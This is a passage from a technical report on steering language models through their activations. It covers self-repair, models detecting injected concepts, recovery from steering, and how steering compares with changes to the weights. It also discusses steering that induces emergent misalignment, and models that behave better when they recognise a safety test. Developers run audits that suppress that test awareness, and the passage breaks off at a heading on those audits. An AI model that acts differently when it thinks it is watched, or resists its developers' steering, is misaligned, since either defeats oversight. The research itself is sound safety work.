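Pushing on the temperature takes 81 times as much intervention energy as changing the setpoint. Tampering with the thermometer takes as little energy as changing the setpoint, but leaves the setpoint as it was. The false cheese location in the maze network was probably like tampering with the thermometer, whereas Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search would change the setpoint.

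The resistance also has a limit. With the setpoint at 20, the heater's output falls to zero when the outside heat reaches 20. The heater can't cool the room, so any further heat raises the temperature by its full amount. At 30 units of outside heat, the formula gives 21 degrees, but the room is at 30.

A thermostat therefore leaves the temperature controllable, though it makes one kind of intervention harder, up to a limit, and another kind easier. Three more general arguments about self-directed systems seem to support a stronger conclusion.

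### Requisite variety

Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956), a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) gives the example of an industrial robot that installs four types of screw. The robot must distinguish four situations and act differently in each. With two more types of screw, it must handle six. Similarly, if a system can leave its course in ten ways and each needs its own correction, a controller with five responses can correct at most five of them.

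The law applies to the self-correcting system too. The thermostat failed on the hot day because it had no cooling response. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *How can we think the complex?*, add that a controller must know which response suits which situation, but it doesn't have to understand what caused the problem. For example, a central bank can raise interest rates to slow an overheating economy, whatever made it overheat.

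In steering, the law limits how many outcomes an experimenter can choose between. One vector at a fixed dose is a single response, so it can't counter every way a model might return to its original topic. But the law doesn't rule out reaching a particular outcome. Self-regulation inside a system can reduce the variety an outside controller needs, as long as the controller wants to change only the system's overall direction. A driver, for example, doesn't need a separate control for each piston, because the engine coordinates them. Fort's experiments fit this reading, since dictating a text word for word took far more information than choosing between a few outcomes would.

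### Structural determinism

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, to define living systems. They also argued for structural determinism, the view that an outside event only triggers a change in such a system, while the system's own structure determines what the change will be. For example, a drop of water dissolves sugar but rolls off wax because the two materials have different structures.

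Structural determinism is true of a frozen language model. An added vector triggers a change in the output, but the network's weights and current activations determine what that change is. This is why the same vector may redirect an answer at one layer and do nothing at another. But a calculator's structure also determines what happens when someone presses a key, which is what makes it controllable. Structural determinism implies that an outsider needs to know the structure or find a working trigger by trial and error, not that no trigger works. It is also true of systems that correct nothing, so we can't use it to predict whether a model will resist.

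Gershenson measures autopoiesis as the complexity of a system divided by the complexity of its environment. Complexity here is the product of emergence (roughly, unpredictability) and self-organisation (roughly, order), so it is low for anything completely random or completely regular. A ratio above 1 means greater autonomy. The measure sensibly treats autonomy as a matter of degree, but it is a poor test for resistance to steering. Pure noise has zero complexity, so almost any system placed in it would count as highly autonomous, whether or not it corrected its own course.

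### Guiding self-organisation

The third argument comes from research on traffic, cities and economies. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, argue that complex systems tend to resist manipulation because they organise themselves and are robust to moderate disturbances. Forcing such a system takes a lot of effort when the resistance is strong. It is dangerous near a tipping point, where a slightly stronger push may suddenly move the system into a different state. They recommend guiding the system's self-organisation instead.

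Their advice depends on how strongly the parts of the system affect one another. Changing the outside conditions works well when the interactions are weak, but changing the interactions themselves is more promising when they are strong. For example, driver-assistance systems that slightly alter how cars respond to each other can stabilise traffic and reduce congestion. Sending every driver the same traffic-jam warning can fail because too many of them take the same alternative road, but giving drivers different recommendations can produce a nearly optimal distribution of traffic.

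Gershenson reports similar success with traffic lights that adjusted to the cars around them and came close to the theoretical optimum at every traffic density. Engineers wrote the rules that the lights followed, which let them control the result without dictating when each light changed.

Cotsaftis (2007) argues in *What Makes a System Complex?* that detailed control is lost when the parts of a system influence each other much more strongly than anything outside influences them. An outsider can then control fewer independent quantities than the system has. In a gas, for instance, one can set the temperature but not the speed of each molecule.

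Whether a system's own direction or outside influence dominates depends partly on the strength of the steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that an extremely strong steering vector makes a language model's output independent of the prompt. In that sense, outside influence can always dominate, but the resulting text is useless.

All three arguments therefore support the same conclusion as the thermostat example, that the place and kind of intervention matter. Ashby's law also limits how many outcomes a small set of interventions can select. None of the arguments shows that control from outside is impossible, and only experiments can measure how strongly an actual language model resists it.

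### Four reasons why a push may have little effect

When a push on a network has less effect than expected, it is tempting to say that the network resisted. Several different things could have happened, and the heated room has an equivalent for each:

| | In the room | What an experimenter would have to find in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Passive robustness | Thick walls keep out much of the heat | The push has little effect, although no part of the network changes its contribution in response |
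| Compensation | Two heaters share a limited supply, so when one fails the other gets more | Another part's contribution changes and restores some of the output |
| Detection | A thermometer shows that the room is warmer | A signal or a report tracks the disturbance |
| Goal-directed resistance | A thermostat returns the room to its setpoint | Behaviour returns to a course specified in advance, and the correction depends on the departure from it |

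Detection and compensation can each occur without the other. A thermometer measures a room's temperature but doesn't correct it, and a second heater that runs regardless of the temperature adds heat even when the room is already too hot. Goal-directed resistance requires some kind of detection, but the system doesn't have to report in words what it detects.

According to McKenzie and colleagues, Ali and colleagues found in 2025 that steering becomes less effective as Llama 2 models get larger. The larger models may resist steering more, but passive robustness could also explain the finding, because the same change may be smaller relative to the rest of their activations.

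### Compensation by later layers

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer in a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups. The paper also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, even when no layer is disabled.

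Some apparent repair happens only because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the last step. Suppose that one attention head adds 3 in the direction of the right answer, the other components together add another 3 in that direction, and everything else adds 8 at right angles to it. The stream is (6, 8), with a length of 10, so after rescaling to length 1 its value in the right answer's direction is 0.6. If we disable the head, the stream becomes (3, 8), with a length of about 8.5, and the value falls to 0.35. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the value would have fallen to 0.30. The rescaling therefore restores about a sixth of the loss, although the other components' outputs haven't changed.

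*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect on the tokens where each head mattered most. Rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because self-repair varies widely from token to token and the calculation limits values to between 0 and 100%. In this report's terms, this part of self-repair is passive robustness.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of the rest isn't a reaction to damage either. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, whether simple statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry more than half of the model's preference for the right answer.

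They then changed the core's activation gradually. At a dose λ of 1 it has its normal value, at −1 it has the value it takes on the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributes to the right answer, and found that the contribution follows a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

where own is the part that doesn't depend on the core and γ is a fixed number for each component.

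For example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the undamaged model, so it works against the right answer. It contributes +1 at the neutral midpoint and +4 when the core takes the opposite value. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, counteracting the core's signal. Damage that removes this signal changes the contribution from −2 to +1, so an experimenter who compares only the normal and damaged models may wrongly conclude that the component has switched on as a backup.

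Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, as in the example, and positive for the other 16, which reinforced the core. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a flat line followed by a rise.

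However, a straight line doesn't by itself rule out self-regulation. In the thermostat example, with K at 9 and the setpoint at 20, the heater's output also follows a straight line, 18 − 0.9q. But the heater responds to the room's temperature, which includes its own effect, while a later component in a transformer responds to what earlier layers have written. The component can't respond to the final answer, because within a single pass information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Information reaches the earlier layers again only through the token that the model writes, so any regulation of the model's output has to work through the text.

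The compensation was also far from complete. Giving the core its opposite value reduced the overall preference for right answers by 53% to 57%, though the models still preferred the right answer on average. In Llama-3-8B the core is a single neuron, so one neuron can strongly affect a true-or-false judgement even when later components partly cancel its effect.

The study covers one task and one output token. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. A smaller test on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small agreed with the main result. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

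### Detecting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) tested whether models can report that someone has altered their activations. The experimenter adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and almost never reported an injection when there was none.

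A bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so it isn't surprising when the model names the concept. It is more interesting when the model reports an injection, since a bread vector has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) therefore scores naming and reporting separately, over 821 concepts. It excludes garbled and off-topic answers from its detection rates, so the rates apply only to injections mild enough to leave the model coherent.

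The main objection is that steering may make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. A false-positive rate of zero doesn't answer this, because experimenters measure that rate without steering. To check, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B while asking it about either an injected thought or something plainly false, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. If the model detects injections, steering should shift its answer only to the first question. The paper concludes that in small models a general bias towards "yes" confounds the usual test, but it leaves open whether this happens in models as large as Claude Opus 4.

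Avoiding yes-or-no questions can avoid the problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model to identify the position. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights did better than the 10% expected from guessing. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test, so the result concerns favourable cases.

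A model might also notice the injection indirectly, by reading the odd text it wrote under steering. *Latent Introspection* (2026) rules out this explanation by steering the model only while it processes an earlier part of the conversation, not while it writes. The model can then detect the injection only through activations stored from that earlier part.

### How detection works in one model

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and traced the effects in the layers above. Without an injection, a group of features in layers 45 to 61, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no". An injected vector activates many weak features just above layer 37, and these suppress the gates. The main gate is most active without steering and becomes less active as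 the dose grows in either direction, positive or negative.

When Macar and colleagues returned the gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the concept when given the beginning of its answer fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore depend on largely separate parts of the network. They also took pairs of easily detected concepts and steered along the difference between them, first one way and then the other. The model reported an injection both times for 23.3% of pairs, which a single "say yes" direction can't explain.

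A model's ability to detect a change injected into its internal states depends on its training. The version of Gemma3-27B without chat training reported an injection in about 40% of cases, whether or not there was one. In published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from several stages of training, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Models can also hold more information about an injection than they report, so a low detection rate in ordinary answers is weak evidence that the information is missing. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, the detection rate at a lower dose rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a model to detect up to 95.5%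 of injections of new concepts with no false reports.

None of these experiments measured whether the model then corrected its behaviour. A model that reports a "bread" injection may keep writing about bread. Detection could help a model resist steering, but to show that it does, an experimenter would have to block the detection mechanism and see whether the model recovers less often.

### Recovery while the steering continues

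The steering-resistance study by McKenzie and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026, comes closest to testing goal-directed resistance. They asked five models to explain everyday matters, such as how to organise a closet, while steering every token towards an unrelated subject. Models recover only at intermediate steering strengths, so for each subject they looked for a strength at which the first attempt would average 30 out of 100.

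Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of its answers. About half of these restarts led to a better attempt, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The recovery rate was below 1% in the four smaller models. The larger model's size may explain the difference, but the models also differ in architecture and training. The effect doesn't depend on sparse-autoencoder features, since vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%.

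Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. The share of answers with a restart rose to 31.7%, but still only about half of the restarts helped. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network responsible for recovery, and identified 26 features that behave differently when a response matches its prompt and when it doesn't. Switching these features off reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, a fall of 27%. Switching off random features that are equally active didn't reduce it. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happen without them. Eight of them are on average more active when the text is on topic, so the features don't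 seem to simply detect off-topic text.

The evidence that this result extends to new questions is weak. On 20 new prompts, with about 239 answers in each condition, switching off all 26 features reduced the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three answers. The paper reports reductions of 30% to 45% on these prompts, which is true of two subsets of the features but not of the whole set.

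### The role of the text already written

McKenzie and colleagues used a prefilling control to test whether the disturbed activations or the off-topic text triggers a restart. They gave the same model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers as the start of its own answer, then let it continue without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the same prompts under steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering succeeded, compared with about 50% of those under steering.

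The off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even with no sign of the steering vector in the activations. The steering seems to hinder recovery. This fits the earlier point that a transformer can regulate its output only through the text.

A second experiment asked why the model stays on topic after a restart, although the push continues. For 447 successful recoveries, the researchers compared three continuations under steering, scored for relevance:

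| Text before or during the steered continuation | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| No earlier text | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The matched passage raises the score by 21.8 points and the model's own text by 45.8, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism that opposes the steering, but there are simpler explanations. A sentence such as "I made a mistake" may keep a model on topic better than a neutral passage does. There may also be a selection effect, because the 447 cases were chosen for the model's recovery, while the matched passages were not chosen for their success.

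Llama-3.3-70B sometimes acts as a self-directed system by the definition given at the start. It has a course (answering the question), its text shows when it has left that course, and its behaviour returns to it. But it does so rarely and incompletely. It may also recover silently, which the metric does not count. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure silent recoveries with a language model as judge, but gave up because the judge often labelled text as a recovery when a human rater did not.

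Even a low recovery rate could matter in a long task. If each of 20 answers had an independent 3.8% chance of recovery, the chance of at least one recovery would be 54%. With a 14.8% chance per answer, it would be 96%. These figures are only illustrative, since the experiments covered single answers and a recovered model may drift again while the steering continues. They suggest, though, that a warning in the prompt could make sustained steering of an agent much less reliable. This would help against an attacker who can alter activations, but it would equally interfere with steering that developers use to make a model safer.

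The experimenters in this study steered the topic of the model's answer but left the user's question unchanged, which is like heating a room without changing the thermostat setting. A useful next experiment would edit the model's representation of the question instead, then insert off-topic text into its answer. If the model restarted and returned to the edited question, the experimenter would be using its self-correction to steer it.

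## Comparisons of steering with changes to the weights

The most common kind of steering, which adds the same vector at every token, is a small change to the network's parameters, although researchers usually contrast steering with changes to the network.

### A fixed vector is a bias

A layer can have a bias, a fixed vector that it adds to its output whatever the input. Let W be the last weight matrix in a layer's MLP, m the activations that W multiplies, b the bias, and x the residual stream just before the MLP adds its output. The stream after the layer is then

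h = x + Wm + b.

If an experimenter adds αv at every token, the stream becomes

h + αv = x + Wm + (b + αv).

Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to a layer's output gives the same result as changing the layer's bias from b to b + αv, so everything the network computes afterwards is also the same. Llama models have no bias at this point, so b is zero and a developer would have to add the bias term.

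In Llama-3.1-8B, v has 4,096 entries and the model has about 8 billion weights, so the steering amounts to changing about 0.00005% of the parameters. If a separate program adds the vector, the experimenter can switch it off. If a developer saves b + αv in the model's file, the behaviour persists in a fresh conversation, which makes it a structural change by the test given earlier. For fixed steering, an outside push therefore differs from a structural change in where the vector is stored and who can remove it.

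A tiny change to the parameters can still be a large intervention. In the earlier example of a push of length 5 over 500 tokens, the intervention energy is 12,500 whether the vector is added by a steering program or stored in a bias. Storing the vector in the model also doesn't prevent self-correction. If someone saved the "body positions" vector in Llama's bias at the same dose, the model would carry out the same computation as in the steering experiment, and would presumably restart its answers just as often.

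### What a fixed vector can't reproduce

A bias acts at every token, so no bias is equivalent to adding a steering vector at a single token. To imitate that, the changed weights would have to detect the right token and have an effect only there.

The identity also excludes steering that depends on the input, such as activation capping. *ReFT* (2024) introduced a trainable version called representation fine-tuning, which leaves the weights frozen and edits the activations by the rule

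h becomes h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Here R picks out a few directions in activation space, Rh gives the current values along those directions, and Wh + b gives their replacements. R, W and b are learned, and they are separate from the model's own weights. If R picks out only the first entry of h and the replacement value is 5, the edit raises an entry of 3 by 2 and lowers an entry of 7 by 2. A fixed vector would add the same number to both.

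The third exception is a weight change that alters how the network computes a feature. For example, if a unit multiplies its input by 2 and training raises this weight to 2.1, the output rises by 0.3 for an input of 3 but falls by 0.3 for an input of −3, so no single vector can reproduce both changes.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when the two kinds of change agree. To a first approximation, changing a weight matrix W by ΔW has the same effect as changing its input h by Δh if

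WΔh = (ΔW)h.

In the example, an input of 3 requires a shift of 0.15 and an input of −3 requires a shift of −0.15. The steering therefore generally has to vary with the input, and the approximation becomes less accurate as the changes grow. Steering can reproduce a change to the MLP's last matrix when applied after the MLP, but not before it. Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the whole layer, where it can also make up for changes in attention.

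In a simplified layer that outputs x + F(x), where F is the MLP, changing the MLP's last matrix alters F(x) but doesn't change x. Linear steering after the layer acts on the sum, so it generally can't change x and F(x) separately. Each method can therefore produce some functions that the other can't.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) go in the other direction and convert weight changes to steering vectors. They calculate how the activations start to move as they phase in the weight change, then average this movement over many inputs. The conversion loses information in two ways. The bound on the error from the linear approximation grows with the square of the steering strength, and averaging removes any dependence on the input. In the example, inputs of 3 and −3 move the output by 0.3 and −0.3, so the average is zero and the vector captures none of the effect of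 training.

### Accuracy and parameter counts

These limits matter only if real tasks require something a fixed vector cannot do. Steering is usually compared with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which contains 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536.

Adila and colleagues compared several methods on six tasks in reading, common sense, mathematics and nested list operations. Their own method adds a small trainable network after every layer, which computes a push from the current activations. They also tested a version with one fixed vector per layer, which is equivalent to training biases. The table gives the average difference from training all the weights, in percentage points:

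| Method | Parameters trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.41–0.45% | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT | 0.04% | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Input-dependent steering after each layer | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| One fixed vector per layer | 0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

Input-dependent steering came within a point of full training on all three models. Fixed vectors scored 2.4 to 4 points lower than input-dependent steering, with about a thirteenth of the parameters. Their losses varied by task. On Qwen3-4B, a fixed vector per layer lost 11.8 points on nested list operations but none on school maths.

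ReFT's poor results conflict with its original paper, which reported better results than LoRA on several kinds of task with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters. Adila and colleagues applied ReFT at every layer to match their own method, but ReFT's designers choose the layers and token positions for each task. The comparison may therefore understate what ReFT can do.

Adila and colleagues also trained changes to the weights and activations together, forcing the two changes to be perpendicular. If the methods complement each other, the combination should do better than either one alone. It had the best score in three of nine tests and tied for the best in two, which is modest evidence that they do.

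### Training only bias vectors for reasoning

Reasoning is a harder test, because the change has to help over hundreds of dependent tokens. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer to a maths problem was correct. All the original weights stayed frozen. For Llama-3.1-8B this means training 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 in total. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

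| What they trained | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| All weights | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| One vector per layer | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 85.4 |

The vectors recovered 88% to 100% of the gain from full training. When the researchers trained and tested on MATH, a harder dataset, the vectors beat full training by 6.9 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell short by 1.6 to 5.3 points on the other models.

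Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies skills the model already has. Their result supports this, but they assume that a fixed vector can only amplify existing features. The near-zero scores before training probably also exaggerate the gain in reasoning. The test counts an answer only if it is in a specified format, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

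A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), examined what such vectors do. The last layer's vector is present at every token but acts mainly on the first token of the answer, where it promotes words such as "To" and "Step". The second-to-last layer's vector promotes words that describe a procedure and symbols that structure a solution.

Experiments on image and video generators show more clearly how amplifying a skill differs from teaching one. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared steering vectors with a LoRA of the same size. On three of four models, it found no detectable difference in how much of the gain from reinforcement learning the two recovered. On the fourth, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain and the LoRA 69.7%. But when training taught a generator to draw a fictional person it had never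 seen, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness across six such people, less than a LoRA of the same size.

With little data, steering can do better than LoRA even at changing the target behavior. Luo and colleagues used LoRA and their corrected form of query steering to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more truthful, giving both methods the same numbers of examples. Steering was more effective at every number they tried. It also kept general accuracy close to the original level, whereas LoRA reduced it steadily as the number of examples grew. They tested only small sets of contrasting examples, which suit steering, and a larger and more varied training set might change the result.

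### Using a vector during training

Developers can also use a steering vector to influence what the weights learn. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes each vector as the difference between a model's mean activations for answers with the trait and for answers without it.

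Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model is being fine-tuned and removes it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the weights don't have to learn it. For example, if fitting the training data requires a sycophancy level of 10 and the model starts at 2, ordinary fine-tuning has to change the weights enough to add 8. If the vector supplies 6, the weights need to add only 2, and the model ends at 4 once the vector is removed.

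Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that the method works much less neatly in practice. They fine-tuned three models on data that promotes hallucination, meaning made-up facts, and varied the strength of the vector from 0 to 3. HarmBench, a safety test, measures how often a model carries out harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no vector (%) | Harmful requests carried out, strength 3 (%) | Hallucination trait, strength 3 (%) |
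|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The trait was between 89% and 100% after fine-tuning without a vector, so the vector did little to prevent hallucination, but it greatly affected refusal. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reflect the effect on refusal, varying by at most 2.1 points within each series of strengths. This side effect made the models safer on HarmBench, perhaps because it counteracted damage from the fine-tuning data. With a sycophancy vector, the rate on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

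Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, use a vector to teach a model something useful and then discard it. The method has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at each of 512 maths problems. The researchers separate the attempts that reach the right answer within a token limit from all the others, and compute a vector from the difference in average activations.
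2. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives this vector at every token. The push is proportional to the length of the current activation.
3. The original model, the student, writes its own solutions without steering. At each token, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and computes probabilities for the next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

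The student model then runs on its own. On four sets of competition problems, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B rose from 67.6% to 71.9%. The other four models gained 2.2 to 4.7 points. The method had the highest average on all five models, but it led the best alternative by only 0.1 to 1.6 points.

Distillation replaces steering that must be applied continually with a change to the model's weights. A fixed bias could not reproduce this steering exactly, because the steering varies with the length of the activation vector. The student model also learns from text it wrote itself, so its training covers the kinds of situations it will meet without steering.

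### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

Changing a model's weights can affect its behaviour far beyond the training task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code also made it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Steering might have narrower effects, since the experimenter chooses a direction for one behaviour.

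Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on insecure code, ran the same coding requests through the copy and the original, and averaged the differences in activations. They then added the resulting vectors to the original model while it read each prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, the steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories, and gave them more often overall than the fine-tuned copy. The original model almost never gave such answers without steering. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects.

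The vector comes from a model that fine-tuning had already misaligned, so the experiment mainly shows that a fixed direction can reproduce much of the fine-tuning's effect. The higher rate under steering isn't surprising, because Cao and colleagues used a strength of 3, three times the average shift that the fine-tuning had caused. The rate fell at higher strengths as the text degenerated. Because both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, the scores don't distinguish a model with broadly harmful tendencies from one that has merely stopped refusing.

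Some evidence avoids these problems. According to Cao and colleagues, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) directly optimised vectors to make a model write vulnerable code, and these vectors also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. But they cite Korznikov and colleagues (2025) as finding that the effects of their vectors spread little between domains. How a vector is made probably matters a great deal.

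Milder side effects seem to be common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected others, for 67 behaviours in three models, and found widespread effects. These were often lopsided. For example, steering behaviour A might strengthen B while steering B weakened A. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so an experimenter can't rule out a side effect by checking that the directions differ.

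### Steerability appears during training

Steering doesn't change the weights, but it relies on directions the model learned during training. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied when these directions become usable. They took versions of the language model CrystalCoder saved at successive stages of training, briefly trained each to follow instructions so that it could hold a conversation, and computed vectors for six emotions. They added each vector at ten upper layers and asked ChatGPT to rate the emotion in the output.

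The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. The model could express anger in response to prompts well before steering worked. Fear also became steerable early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded more weakly. She and colleagues suggest that to be steerable, a concept must be present in the activations and lie along a consistent direction. Billa's finding that some information is present in a form that steering vectors can't use is consistent with this.

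The exact timing is less certain. The researchers used the same steering strength for every stage and emotion, but the right strength may change as training alters the size of the activations. Using the wrong strength could explain some of the early failures.

Still, the result implies that steering depends on training, which creates the directions that steering uses. If a model has no usable direction for a concept, it may need more training before a vector can affect that concept. It may also be possible to train a network to have these directions in known places.

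### Putting a function in a chosen place

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed a way to do this. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight, and all the weights can change. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest case,

change in a weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient,

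where a mask of 0 prevents the weight from learning from that example and a mask of 1 lets it learn normally. For instance, a developer could let only one block of the network learn from texts about dangerous viruses. Deleting the block later should remove most of that knowledge and leave the rest intact.

Cloud and colleagues used the method to remove capabilities in this way, and to put different behaviours of a reinforcement-learning agent in separate modules. It localised capabilities even when they applied the masks to only part of the relevant data. This matters because nobody can label every text on a subject.

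Routing addresses the redundancy that limited the maze experiments. If training confines a function to one place, a small intervention there should control more of it. However, the developer must choose the function before training, whereas a steering vector can target a behaviour that someone notices after training.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, says that trying to block a direction outright works less well. In its example, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate language, and the developer wants it to learn only the maths. Removing the "pirate" direction from the gradient fails because using pirate language still improves the model's fit to the training data, so the model learns another way to represent it. The essay cites gradient routing and preventative steering among its inspirations for methods that avoid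 this conflict with the data. Goodfire sells this approach, and the essay argues for a research programme more than it reports results.

### When to change the structure

The strongest argument for changing the weights is that the change persists without anyone having to reapply it. It works in every new conversation and for users who have no access to the activations. A developer can also merge a LoRA into the existing weights, so that it adds no computation when the model runs. Ostermann and colleagues recommend weight changes for behaviour that should be global, lasting and general, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on context. They base this on a qualitative comparison of methods, which they call "indicative rather than definitive", but the recommendation fits the evidence above.

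Changes to the weights persist, which is a disadvantage when they turn out to be wrong. Ostermann and colleagues describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse, but a developer who kept the old weights can reload them, and removing a LoRA that was kept separate from the weights is as easy as removing a steering vector. Reversal is harder when further training has built on the change, because going back also discards the later improvements. A model that other people have downloaded is also hard to recall. With steering, an operator can change the strength from one token to the next.

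Steering and changing the weights both have side effects, and neither method reliably limits them better. Most side effects of steering end when the steering stops, although text already in the conversation can prolong them, while those of weight changes persist. A lasting change also doesn't necessarily improve results. Fine-tuning a small Llama model for self-correction made it restart more often without making its restarts more successful.

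Few comparisons use long tasks with tools. In the REVEAL experiments, steering did slightly better than fine-tuning on the same recorded attempts, but chance could easily explain the difference. Most of the other comparisons test single answers, so they can't show which method remains more effective over hundreds of actions.

The bias identity suggests a low-compute test that developers can run before deciding to retrain a model. They train one vector per layer on the target behaviour and keep everything else frozen. If the vectors achieve nearly the full effect on new tasks, the existing weights already contain most of what the behaviour needs, and the developers only have to decide whether to store the vectors in the model. If the vectors fall well short while a LoRA of the same size succeeds, the behaviour probably requires changes that depend on the input.

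## How AI developers use internal interventions in audits

Developers also steer their own models in audits before release, to learn what the models' good behaviour depends on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports such audits in its system cards, the documents on tests and risks published with new models. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The audits address this problem by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. If this makes the model misbehave, its good results probably depended partly on that representation.

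### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

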